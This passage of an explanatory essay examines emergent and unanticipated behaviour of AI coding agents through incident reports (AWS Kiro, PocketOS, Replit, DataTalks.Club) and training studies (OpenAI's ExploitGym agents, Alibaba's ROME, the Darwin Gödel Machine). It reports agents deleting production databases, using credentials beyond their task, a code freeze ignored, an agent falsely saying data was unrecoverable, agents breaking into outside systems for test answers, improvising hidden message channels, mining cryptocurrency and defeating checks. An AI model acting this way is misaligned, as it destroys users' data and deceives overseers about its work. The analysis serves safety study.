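# Emergent and unanticipated behaviour of AI agents working together in complex software environments

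## Agents, shared software and what counts as unanticipated

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on a task by taking actions and reacting to the results. Companies now let agents write code, change server settings and exchange work with one another under light human supervision. The agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for and that their developers did not foresee. Several competing explanations for this behaviour suggest different remedies: restricting agents' access, training them differently, or testing whole groups of them.

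### What an agent is made of

For years, people in the software industry used the word "agent" without agreeing on what it meant. The programmer Simon Willison had avoided the word for that reason. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It cannot open a file or restart a server on its own. A second program, called the harness, writes the prompt, sends it to the model, runs any tool the model's answer calls for, and puts the result into the next prompt. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agent as the model plus the harness.

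Suppose a team asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model first outputs a request to read the test file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt. It next outputs a request to run the test, and the harness returns the error message. The model then requests an edit and another test run, and this repeats until the test passes or the harness reaches a limit on steps. The main difference from an ordinary script is that no programmer wrote this sequence in advance. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that agents are more flexible than older automation but often less predictable.

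The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the harness also has to supply memory. It does this by storing earlier steps, notes and instructions and feeding selected parts back to the model. Many systems keep these in ordinary text files, and Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, stress that the system can rewrite them while it runs. A self-revising agent changes its own instructions, memory, tools or code between tasks, so its later behaviour may depend on text that no engineer has read.

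An agent's permissions are the actions the software technically allows its account to take. They are usually broader than its scope, which is what people asked and authorised it to do. For example, an agent asked to edit one file in a code repository can often edit all of them.

Words such as "plan" and "coordinate" are very common in this field. Reid and colleagues use them as shorthand for outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them, without claiming that anything like human thought lies behind them. This is a sensible way to read the words in other work too.

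### How agents come to affect one another

Some agents interact because an engineer connected them. In a common arrangement, a coordinating agent splits a job into parts, hands each part to another agent and assembles the results. Reid and colleagues describe an office in which an agent that processes new employees has to work with one that sets up computer accounts and another that arranges pay. In such systems the designers know, at least in principle, which agent passes what to which.

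Other agents interact through shared state, which is anything that several agents can read or change, such as a file store, a code repository, a database or a cache of software packages. Suppose two teams each run an agent, and the agents never exchange messages. One agent tidies a shared code library every evening and renames a function. The other finds its nightly job broken and restores the old name. Each does its own task correctly, but they keep undoing each other's work until a person notices. The teams have created a multi-agent system without intending to, because what each agent does now depends on the other.

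Agents can also communicate through shared state that nobody intended for messages. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared package store as a message board.

### Live systems and copies

Software companies keep several versions of their systems running. Production is the live system, with real customers and real data. Staging is a copy on which engineers try changes first. Changes normally go through some procedure, such as automatic tests and a second person's approval, before they move from staging to production. A sandbox is an environment meant to be closed off from other systems, so that a program can run or an agent can train without affecting anything outside.

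The separation between staging and production is weaker than it sounds, because both run the same software and accept the same commands. Sometimes the only difference between a command that clears a test database and one that clears the customers' database is a name in a settings file. Administrative commands also act on whole objects at once. Deleting paper records would take a person weeks, giving a colleague time to notice, but an account with the right to delete a database can do so in seconds. The software checks that the account has this right, but it cannot check whether the deletion is a good idea.

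Safeguards built for other failures may not help when an agent deletes data. Some firms keep two production setups and install each new version on the idle one, so that they can undo a bad release by switching customers back. This works well against faulty code, but if both setups use the same database and an agent deletes it, switching back does not restore the data. Continuously updated copies of the database have a similar weakness, because they copy the deletion too.

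Solomon Hykes jokingly defined an agent at a conference as a language model "wrecking its environment in a loop", a definition Willison (2025) repeated with approval. The loop matters here because an agent can try another command within seconds of a failed one, and its permissions limit how much damage the next attempt can do.

### Four properties that people confuse

Behaviour is unanticipated when the designers did not foresee it, whether one agent or many produced it. It is emergent when a group shows it because its members interact, and no member shows it when working alone. It is out of scope when it goes beyond what people asked for and authorised. It is harmful when it leaves somebody worse off. Each of these properties can occur without the other three, but they are easy to confuse because a serious incident may have all four.

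An agent asked to speed up a slow web page might do so with a database feature that nobody on the team had heard of. The team would not have anticipated this, but it involves only one agent, which stayed within its task and made the page faster.

Suppose fifty agents each send their work to whichever of two servers had the shorter queue a minute ago. They all pick the same server, its queue grows, and they all move to the other, so the load swings back and forth. The swing is emergent because one agent alone would not cause it, since its own jobs barely lengthen a queue. If the engineers ran a simulation beforehand and bought enough capacity, the swing is also expected, stays within scope and does no harm.

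An agent told to change one file also corrects a spelling mistake in a neighbouring file. The team has seen this model do the same many times and finds the correction useful. The edit is out of scope but has none of the other properties.

Finally, a shop's engineers tell an agent to run an upgrade that they know will take the site offline for an hour, and customers lose their orders. Here a single agent caused harm by doing what the engineers told it to do, and the result was what they expected.

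Real systems produce a mixture of helpful and harmful unanticipated behaviour. AgentVerse is an experimental system whose designers assigned roles to the agents and fixed the stages of their work. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the agents still behaved in ways nobody had designed: they offered to help one another, conformed when criticised, and occasionally acted destructively. A count of "unanticipated behaviours" in AgentVerse would group the offers of help with the destructive acts.

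### What "emergent" means

In everyday speech, something emerges when it is new, coherent and somewhat surprising, such as the internet. Philosophers use a stricter notion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes in general terms as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust that compose it, yet it has its own regular behaviour, which a meteorologist can study without knowing any particle physics.

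The definition of emergence most useful for software comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule that governs how the parts change from one moment to the next and outside conditions that affect them, including the starting state. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulating the system, applying the rule step by step and observing what happens.

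His main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to predict indefinitely. The "glider", a group of five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Another group of five, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable pattern that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

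Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". Weak emergence is compatible with good prediction. In the Game of Life, nobody can say in general whether a given random starting grid will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run many random grids and estimate the probability. Similarly, a company can run its agents many times before release and see how often a behaviour turns up, so an emergent behaviour may still have been foreseeable. These trials must resemble the conditions in which the agents will be used. Bedau concedes that exact prediction of a system open to outside influence requires knowing every such influence, and agents that read web pages and users' messages are open in this way.

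Bedau admits that his definition covers a great deal, possibly even a knife's capacity to slice bread. Some philosophers object that it describes only the limits of human knowledge. He answers that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. A later paper, *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, points out that the original account counts large-scale randomness as emergent. This objection has some force for language models, because their outputs usually contain an element of chance. Twenty agents working separately would produce a jumble that nobody could derive without running them, even though they never interacted. For groups of agents, the definition should therefore also require that the behaviour arises from interaction and disappears when each agent works alone.

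Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter test. They measure how much the actions of two agents, $X_1$ and $X_2$, reveal about an outcome $Y$, and split that information into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Redundant information (Red) is available from either agent alone, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. A system counts as emergent only if its synergistic information is above zero.

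Suppose one agent maintains the program that writes dates and another maintains the program that reads them. Each switches to a new date format with probability one half, independently of the other, and the service breaks if exactly one of them switches. Knowing what one agent did leaves the chance of a breakdown at one half, so neither agent's log alone gives any information about whether the service breaks. The two logs together determine whether it breaks, which is one bit of information, all of it synergy.

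The test excludes some things that people call emergent. Reid and colleagues list "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, among the failures of multi-agent systems. On the stricter view, this is mostly the same fault repeated, since it would have been visible in any one agent's log.

Behaviour that looks unimpressive can also pass the test. In the guessing game of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. Their only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl and Rosas report that groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between members, and that synergy alone did not predict success.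 So agents can meet a formal standard of emergence without communicating with one another, being organised or doing well at the task.

Such measurements need many observations of the same system, and an incident in a company's production environment usually happens only once. Investigators can then make only a cruder comparison, by asking whether one agent with the same task and permissions would have done the same thing. Even if the group clearly behaves differently from the single agent, it may be unclear where the behaviour came from. Project Sid placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they became farmers, miners and guards and followed tax rules. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the models' training data describe such roles at length, so the agents may have reproduced a familiar pattern rather than developed a new one.

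### Three explanations

One explanation, which Amazon gave for an outage at its cloud business AWS, is that somebody gave a program more access than its task needed and no check stopped the program. Another is that the models learned the behaviour in training, for instance because they were rewarded for high scores reached in ways the designers did not want, a problem known as reward hacking. The third is that the behaviour arises from interactions between agents, so that, as Reid and colleagues argue, agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

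Permissions, training and interaction can all help explain the same incident. Only the explanation from interaction requires a group of agents. The explanations also differ in what it would have taken to foresee the behaviour. A review of access rights would be enough if the fault lay in permissions, and a good test of a single agent would be enough if it lay in training, but if it lay in the interaction, somebody would have to run the agents together. The explanations also differ in whether rules made for people apply. If the fault lies in permissions, a person granted them, and ordinary rules about negligence and approval can apply to that person. If it lies in training, the responsible people may work at a different company from the one that suffered the damage. If it lies in the interaction, every person and every agent involved may have followed the rules.

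## The view that permissions and procedure failed

Amazon blamed the AWS outage on an engineer's excessive access, and on this view it hardly matters that an AI agent made the change. In its reply to the *Financial Times*, which broke the story, Amazon wrote that the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action".

Amazon's argument is strong, although the company was defending its own product. The software checks only the account's rights, so it treats a command the same way whether it came from an agent, a script or an engineer. If the account lacks the necessary right, the command fails, however bad the judgement behind it. A company that sets access rights correctly therefore doesn't have to predict what its agents will do.

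Least privilege is the security engineering rule that each account gets only the access its task needs. An agent that edits web pages needs permission to write to the folder that holds them, but not to delete a database. Engineers can often list what a job requires, even though nobody can list every mistake an agent might make. Companies often delay deletions so that somebody can undo them, as well as requiring a second person's approval.

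Many practitioners attribute the recent incidents to failures of permissions and procedure. The engineering publication LeadDev warned that broad permissions and limited oversight can quickly turn decisions about access into risks to live systems. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* blames "the architecture, not the AI model", although ServiceNow has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software for controlling agents. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on agents. The announcement by the American agency, CISA (2026), lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than intended, first among the new risks. The list also includes emergent behaviour, so the agencies don't treat access as the whole problem.

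Four well-known incidents offer a test of this view. Each of them involved one agent, so interaction between agents cannot explain any of them.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

The *Financial Times* based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

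Amazon replied that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It attributed the event to a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions attached to an account. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts.

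Amazon's reply and the newspaper's report agree on more than the reply's tone suggests. Both describe an outage in December when an engineer with too much access was using an AI tool. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, which is consistent with the claim that no second approval had been required before. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. Its reply does not mention a deletion, so that detail comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources.

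They disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is largely about which part of the company had the problem. They also disagree about whether the AI tool caused the December outage or was merely in use at the time.

Nobody has published Kiro's outputs, so it is unclear what Kiro assumed about the environment. It may have correctly judged that a rebuild would clear the fault but failed to consider the customers using the system. It could have checked whether the environment was live, or asked the engineer. A role without permission to delete that environment would have stopped both Kiro and the engineer, and a mandatory second approval might have. Neither side reports any lost customer data. Amazon's account of how the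 damage became possible is consistent with the public evidence.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while he was still waiting to hear whether he would get his data back.

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required a token, a credential that lets a program send commands to Railway, and Cursor found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. A single command took nine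 seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Crane could see.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion because, as ServiceNow points out, a model can write a fluent explanation afterwards that has no causal relationship to what happened. The guess is consistent with the other facts, though, since the agent was working on a staging problem.

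The agent could have queried Railway's software to see which environments used the volume, or read the documentation. Eleven days earlier, another customer had asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, as the documentation warned. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website's control panel. This supports the view that access was the problem, because anyone with a suitable token could have caused the same loss.

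Several limits would have stopped the agent. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular environments or operations. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. A token tied to staging would not have worked on the live database. A delay before deletion would have left time to undo the command, and Railway has since added one.

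The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. According to Crane, nobody made that decision, because the agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use. A company applying least privilege therefore has to count every credential the agent can find on the machine, not just the ones it hands over, or it will underestimate what the agent can do.

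PocketOS first relied on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. These statements contradict Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data.

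### Replit

The company Replit makes an agent that builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 the agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, who had been building an app with it for nine days. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

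In screenshots described by Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had assumed its change would be safe. A query can return nothing because there is no data to lose or because it searched the wrong place. Counting the records in the main tables, or comparing them with an earlier copy, would have shown which was the case.

Replit used the same database for testing and live use, which SaaStr says its team had never suspected. With a simple limit, giving the agent access only to a separate test database, the deletion would have done little damage. The freeze was only a sentence in the agent's prompt, so it worked only if the agent followed it, as people usually do. The Stack (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing the automatic separation of test and live databases. According to Replit's documentation,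 every published app now gets its own production database.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, because Replit had a documented rollback feature. Lemkin recovered the database, within a couple of hours according to reports that The Stack later cited. Better permissions would have prevented the deletion but not the false statement, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery.

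There are reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this case. The Stack noted at the time that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also suggested that the word "production" somewhat overstated the status of a quickly made project.

### DataTalks.Club

The DataTalks.Club incident is the best documented, because its owner, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, described every step, including his own mistakes. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post on his blog alexeyondata, explains how he lost the live course platform on 26 February 2026 while moving a different website to AWS.

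He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to build a second copy of everything. He stopped it partway and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

Meanwhile he fetched the old state file in a compressed archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then wrote that deleting the items through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing them separately, and ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in the state file. Because the file had been replaced, the command deleted the live database, network,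 servers and automatic backups, rather than only the duplicates.

The agent had treated the state file as a list of duplicates. It could have checked by first having Terraform list what it would destroy. Deletion protection on the database would have blocked the command. Claude Code had recommended a separate Terraform setup for the new website, which would have kept the course platform out of reach, but Grigorev had turned the idea down to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

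AWS still held a copy of the database that did not appear in Grigorev's account, and restored it after 24 hours. One of its tables contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault, and he repeated in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he did not blame Claude. He had run the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission, and he saw the final command but did not stop it. But he also said that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command, because he knows exactly what it does. This counts against the claim that anyone with the same access would have done the same damage. The access made the loss possible, but it also depended on who was running the commands and how closely Grigorev was watching.

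### What access does not explain

It helps to separate the frequency of mistakes from their consequences. Suppose that an agent or a person takes $n$ actions, that a share $m$ of them are destructive mistakes, that the access controls let through a share $g$ of those mistakes, and that each one that gets through costs $L$ on average. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times m \times g \times L$$

Least privilege lowers $g$, while backups and delayed deletion lower $L$. The best argument for restricting access first is that if $g$ is zero, the number of mistakes doesn't affect the loss.

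Amazon made two claims about different parts of this formula. Its claim that any tool could have caused the outage is about $g$ and is very plausible. Its other claim, reported by The Decoder, is about $m$: the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence", and Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Supporting this would require comparing error rates between engineers who use agents and engineers who don't, and Amazon's public reply contains no such figures. The four incidents cannot settle the matter either. They became known because an agent caused damage, and cases in which an agent stopped and asked a question rarely make the news.

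An agent's access also doesn't explain why it chose one action over another. Crane's token would have let the agent do many harmless things at Railway, and the agent could also have reported the faulty credential and stopped, but it deleted a volume. In the AWS case, if the newspaper's sources are right, the engineer's role let Kiro make smaller repairs as well as remove the whole environment.

Abdelwahab writes for Railway, whose access controls allowed the PocketOS deletion, and he does not think access fully explains it. He argues that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, and that this interpretation can drift. People know that "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them alike, but agents often don't know this or get it wrong. He offers no measurements, and Railway has an interest in sharing the blame. However, his description matches the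 PocketOS case, in which the agent treated deletion as a way to fix something else.

PocketOS's agent had been instructed never to guess and not to run destructive commands that the user had not requested. The second instruction mentioned only version-control commands, though its purpose was clear enough. Supporters of the access view answer that a prompt is advice and that companies should not use it as a safeguard. That is sensible for anyone protecting a database, but it does not explain why a model given such a rule did not follow it.

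Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary scripts. An engineer can read a script and see which rights it uses, but nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance. Some tasks cannot be done without dangerous rights. Grigorev's clean-up required the right to delete things, so he needed to limit what the agent could delete rather than ban deletion altogether.

A list of forbidden commands does not provide such a boundary. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev retells a post he saw about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a short program to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but there are usually several ways to delete a file, and a filter has to block all of them. Grigorev concludes that an agent should have no way to reach a serious production database. But he kept a single AWS account for his own projects because full separation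 seemed like too much work for one person. Many small firms will probably make the same choice.

Some failures don't involve excessive access. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links crashes of Amazon's retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Limits on deletion would not correct such advice. OpenAI's agents built their first message board using access they already had, and no one could have learned from a list of their permissions that they would use it that way.

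### The careless engineer

Defenders of the access view can reply that the same question arises about people. When an engineer deletes the wrong database, the engineer's permissions explain why the deletion was possible but not why the engineer typed the command. Good investigators don't need a full answer to that. They assume that somebody will eventually make a mistake, ask why one mistake could cause so much damage, and add a delay or a second approval.

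The companies in these incidents did much the same. Railway delayed deletions, Replit separated its databases and Amazon required peer review. These measures protect against careless people as well as agents. The reply is therefore right that a company can make a repeat much less likely without knowing why the agent acted as it did.

The comparison is weaker on how often mistakes happen. Abdelwahab notes that agents work faster than people and take more turns, and that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. In the formula above, this means a larger $n$ and possibly a larger $L$, even if an agent is no more likely than a person to make a mistake on any single action. A model's bad habits can also affect many companies at once, while one engineer's mostly affect one employer.

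Carelessness does not obviously describe everything the agents did, either. If an engineer fixed a staging fault by searching unrelated files for a credential and then using it to delete storage on a guess, colleagues would probably think the engineer reckless. They would want to know whether the engineer was exhausted, badly trained or under pressure to finish, because each calls for a different response. For an agent, the corresponding questions are about its prompt and what its developer rewarded during training. PocketOS can protect its database without answering them. Anthropic has more reason to answer them, because its models work in many companies' systems and it does not set the permissions there.

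## The view that training put the behaviour into the models

The agent at PocketOS couldn't get past a faulty credential, so it looked for another. One explanation is that training produces this habit, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks and the models learn to keep going and use whatever they can access. On this view, a thousand agents with the habit cause more trouble than one only because there are more of them, not because they work as a group.

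A short calculation makes the claim about numbers exact. If each agent has a probability $p$ of breaking out of its task, and the agents have no influence on one another, the chance that at least one of $N$ agents does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a developer who tests 20 agents has a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 1,200 agents, the chance is about 70%. A large deployment can therefore show behaviour that small tests missed, even if the agents never interact.

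### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In its simplest form the adjustment after one attempt is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

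Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R$ for the attempt's score, $b$ for the average score and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step $t$, given what it had seen, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that action more likely. Because the score is for the whole attempt, training raises the probability of every action in an above-average attempt, including any the designers would have objected to.

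A rare shortcut can spread quickly under this kind of pressure. In a simplified example, a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts. The shortcut succeeds nine times in ten, honest work succeeds once in ten, and each round of training teaches the model to imitate only its successes. The shortcut's share of attempts rises to about 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. If the task is impossible, honest work never succeeds and the model has only the shortcut to imitate. Real training is more complicated, and developers try to catch shortcuts before rewarding them.

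OpenAI found real examples in its own training runs. In July 2026 its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test they were taking. In the "Lessons for Alignment" section of its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to training.

One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It gained access to the original program, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post timestamped noon on 22 April 2025 on a local social media site, but the interface had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and also received a reward. OpenAI had not meant to set a task without a proper solution, but says it trains at too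 large a scale to ensure that every task works as intended.

OpenAI later reviewed the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It reported that cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident, as did out-of-bounds probing in one of them. These increases are what we would expect if training put the behaviour into the models, and they are better evidence than any single example. But they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the models found more openings because they were becoming more capable.

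In most cases of cheating, the models found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. An engineer might well earn praise for doing this at work, and OpenAI concedes that it is hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts, which it often wants agents to find. The models also sometimes tried to hide from automated graders how they had obtained an answer, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

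In the mechanism's last step, the behaviour transfers to settings outside training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave on other subjects. OpenAI's agents needed little transfer because they trained and took tests in the same research environment, with the same package service.

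### Persistence and improvised messages

OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity as an internal research prototype that it had trained to be highly persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to take part in the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

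Some of this is simply because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that hasn't solved it has more time to look around. But persistence would cause harm by giving an agent that extra time, since an agent that gave up when the intended routes ran out would never reach the unintended ones. OpenAI doesn't propose to train persistence away, because long and difficult work depends on it.

OpenAI also traces the message board to training. It trains its models to share work with copies of themselves through an official collaboration tool. Its review found that in rare cases agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and that training reinforced this. Typically, one agent left notes in a shared system, as a memory aid or to test something, and another found them and inferred that other agents were present.

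OpenAI believes that the habit spread from training with the official tool, but it does not describe testing this by training a model without the tool. Its measurements only partly fit the explanation. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, which is surprising if training rewarded such communication. But the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents against the designers' intentions, rose sharply.

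Another of OpenAI's results limits what training can explain. After the incident, the company measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same models, with unchanged parameters, ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's request). Supporters of the training view can accept this, because models also learn in training to follow system prompts, but they cannot claim that a model cheats regardless of where it runs.

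OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages that led other agents away from their goal. Such messages are only possible in a group, so OpenAI's account does not attribute the behaviour to training alone either.

### ROME

Alibaba's coding model ROME is a less clear case. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces the model, reports that a firewall alert flagged traffic from the training servers that suggested attempts to reach internal systems and mine cryptocurrency. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. When the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs, the team compared their timing with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

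In one episode, the agent opened a remote-access connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside address. The team also found that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. No one had prompted the agent to take either action, and its tasks did not require them. The agent's framework used a single control loop and delegated subtasks as tool calls, so the behaviour cannot be attributed to a group of independent agents.

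*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but its account of the episodes does not fully support that label. Copying a reference program raises the score on a programming task, but mining cryptocurrency does not obviously help to fix a bug. The account does not report whether the episodes earned higher scores, or whether the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning began. ROME had already trained on a huge amount of public code and on records of other models at work, and may have been reproducing something from that data. In either case the behaviour came from training in the broad sense, but reward hacking would explain it only if it raised the model's reward.

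The Alibaba team responded by building tasks with hidden security traps and adding them to the training data, along with examples of how to complete them safely. The paper also reports that a noticeable share of the expert demonstrations the team collected passed their tests despite containing errors, so training on them risked teaching those errors.

### Agents that revise themselves

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. A self-revising agent adds a second loop outside the model. If a change to the agent raises the score, later versions build on that change. A shortcut can spread this way even if nobody retrains the model.

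The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs aren't feasible in practice, so the system tests each rewrite instead. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Low scorers stay in the archive too, so scores mostly affect which versions are picked as parents.

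After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models stayed frozen. Most of the improvements were mundane, such as more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes and found no harmful behaviour.

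In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out the results of tools it had never run, which it sometimes did. One version scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications by defeating the check, which it had been explicitly told not to do, and it still invented results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. Nobody changed the model's parameters, so selection by score was enough to produce the shortcut.

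Shao and colleagues looked for damage from self-revision in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked through software repairs for three rounds and kept notes on what had succeeded. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with the notes in its prompt. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

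They also simulated a customer service agent that stored users' ratings. Its behaviour was stable until around the sixtieth conversation, then collapsed. The agent had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun offering refunds to please people. It learned this after release, so no training run would have shown it.

After 20 rounds of an automatic search for a better coding workflow, an agent's refusal rate for malicious requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and chose one. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most dangerous.

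The result for tools is weaker evidence. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But language models often write insecure code anyway, and the test did not compare these agents with ones that made a new tool each time. The refusal figures show that self-revision can weaken safety training, but an agent that complies with a malicious request is still doing what somebody asked, whereas OpenAI's agents and ROME did things that nobody had asked for.

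Newer systems can change more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the rules for choosing parents were fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. Because such agents keep changing, a safety review covers only the version reviewed.

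### Agents tested one at a time

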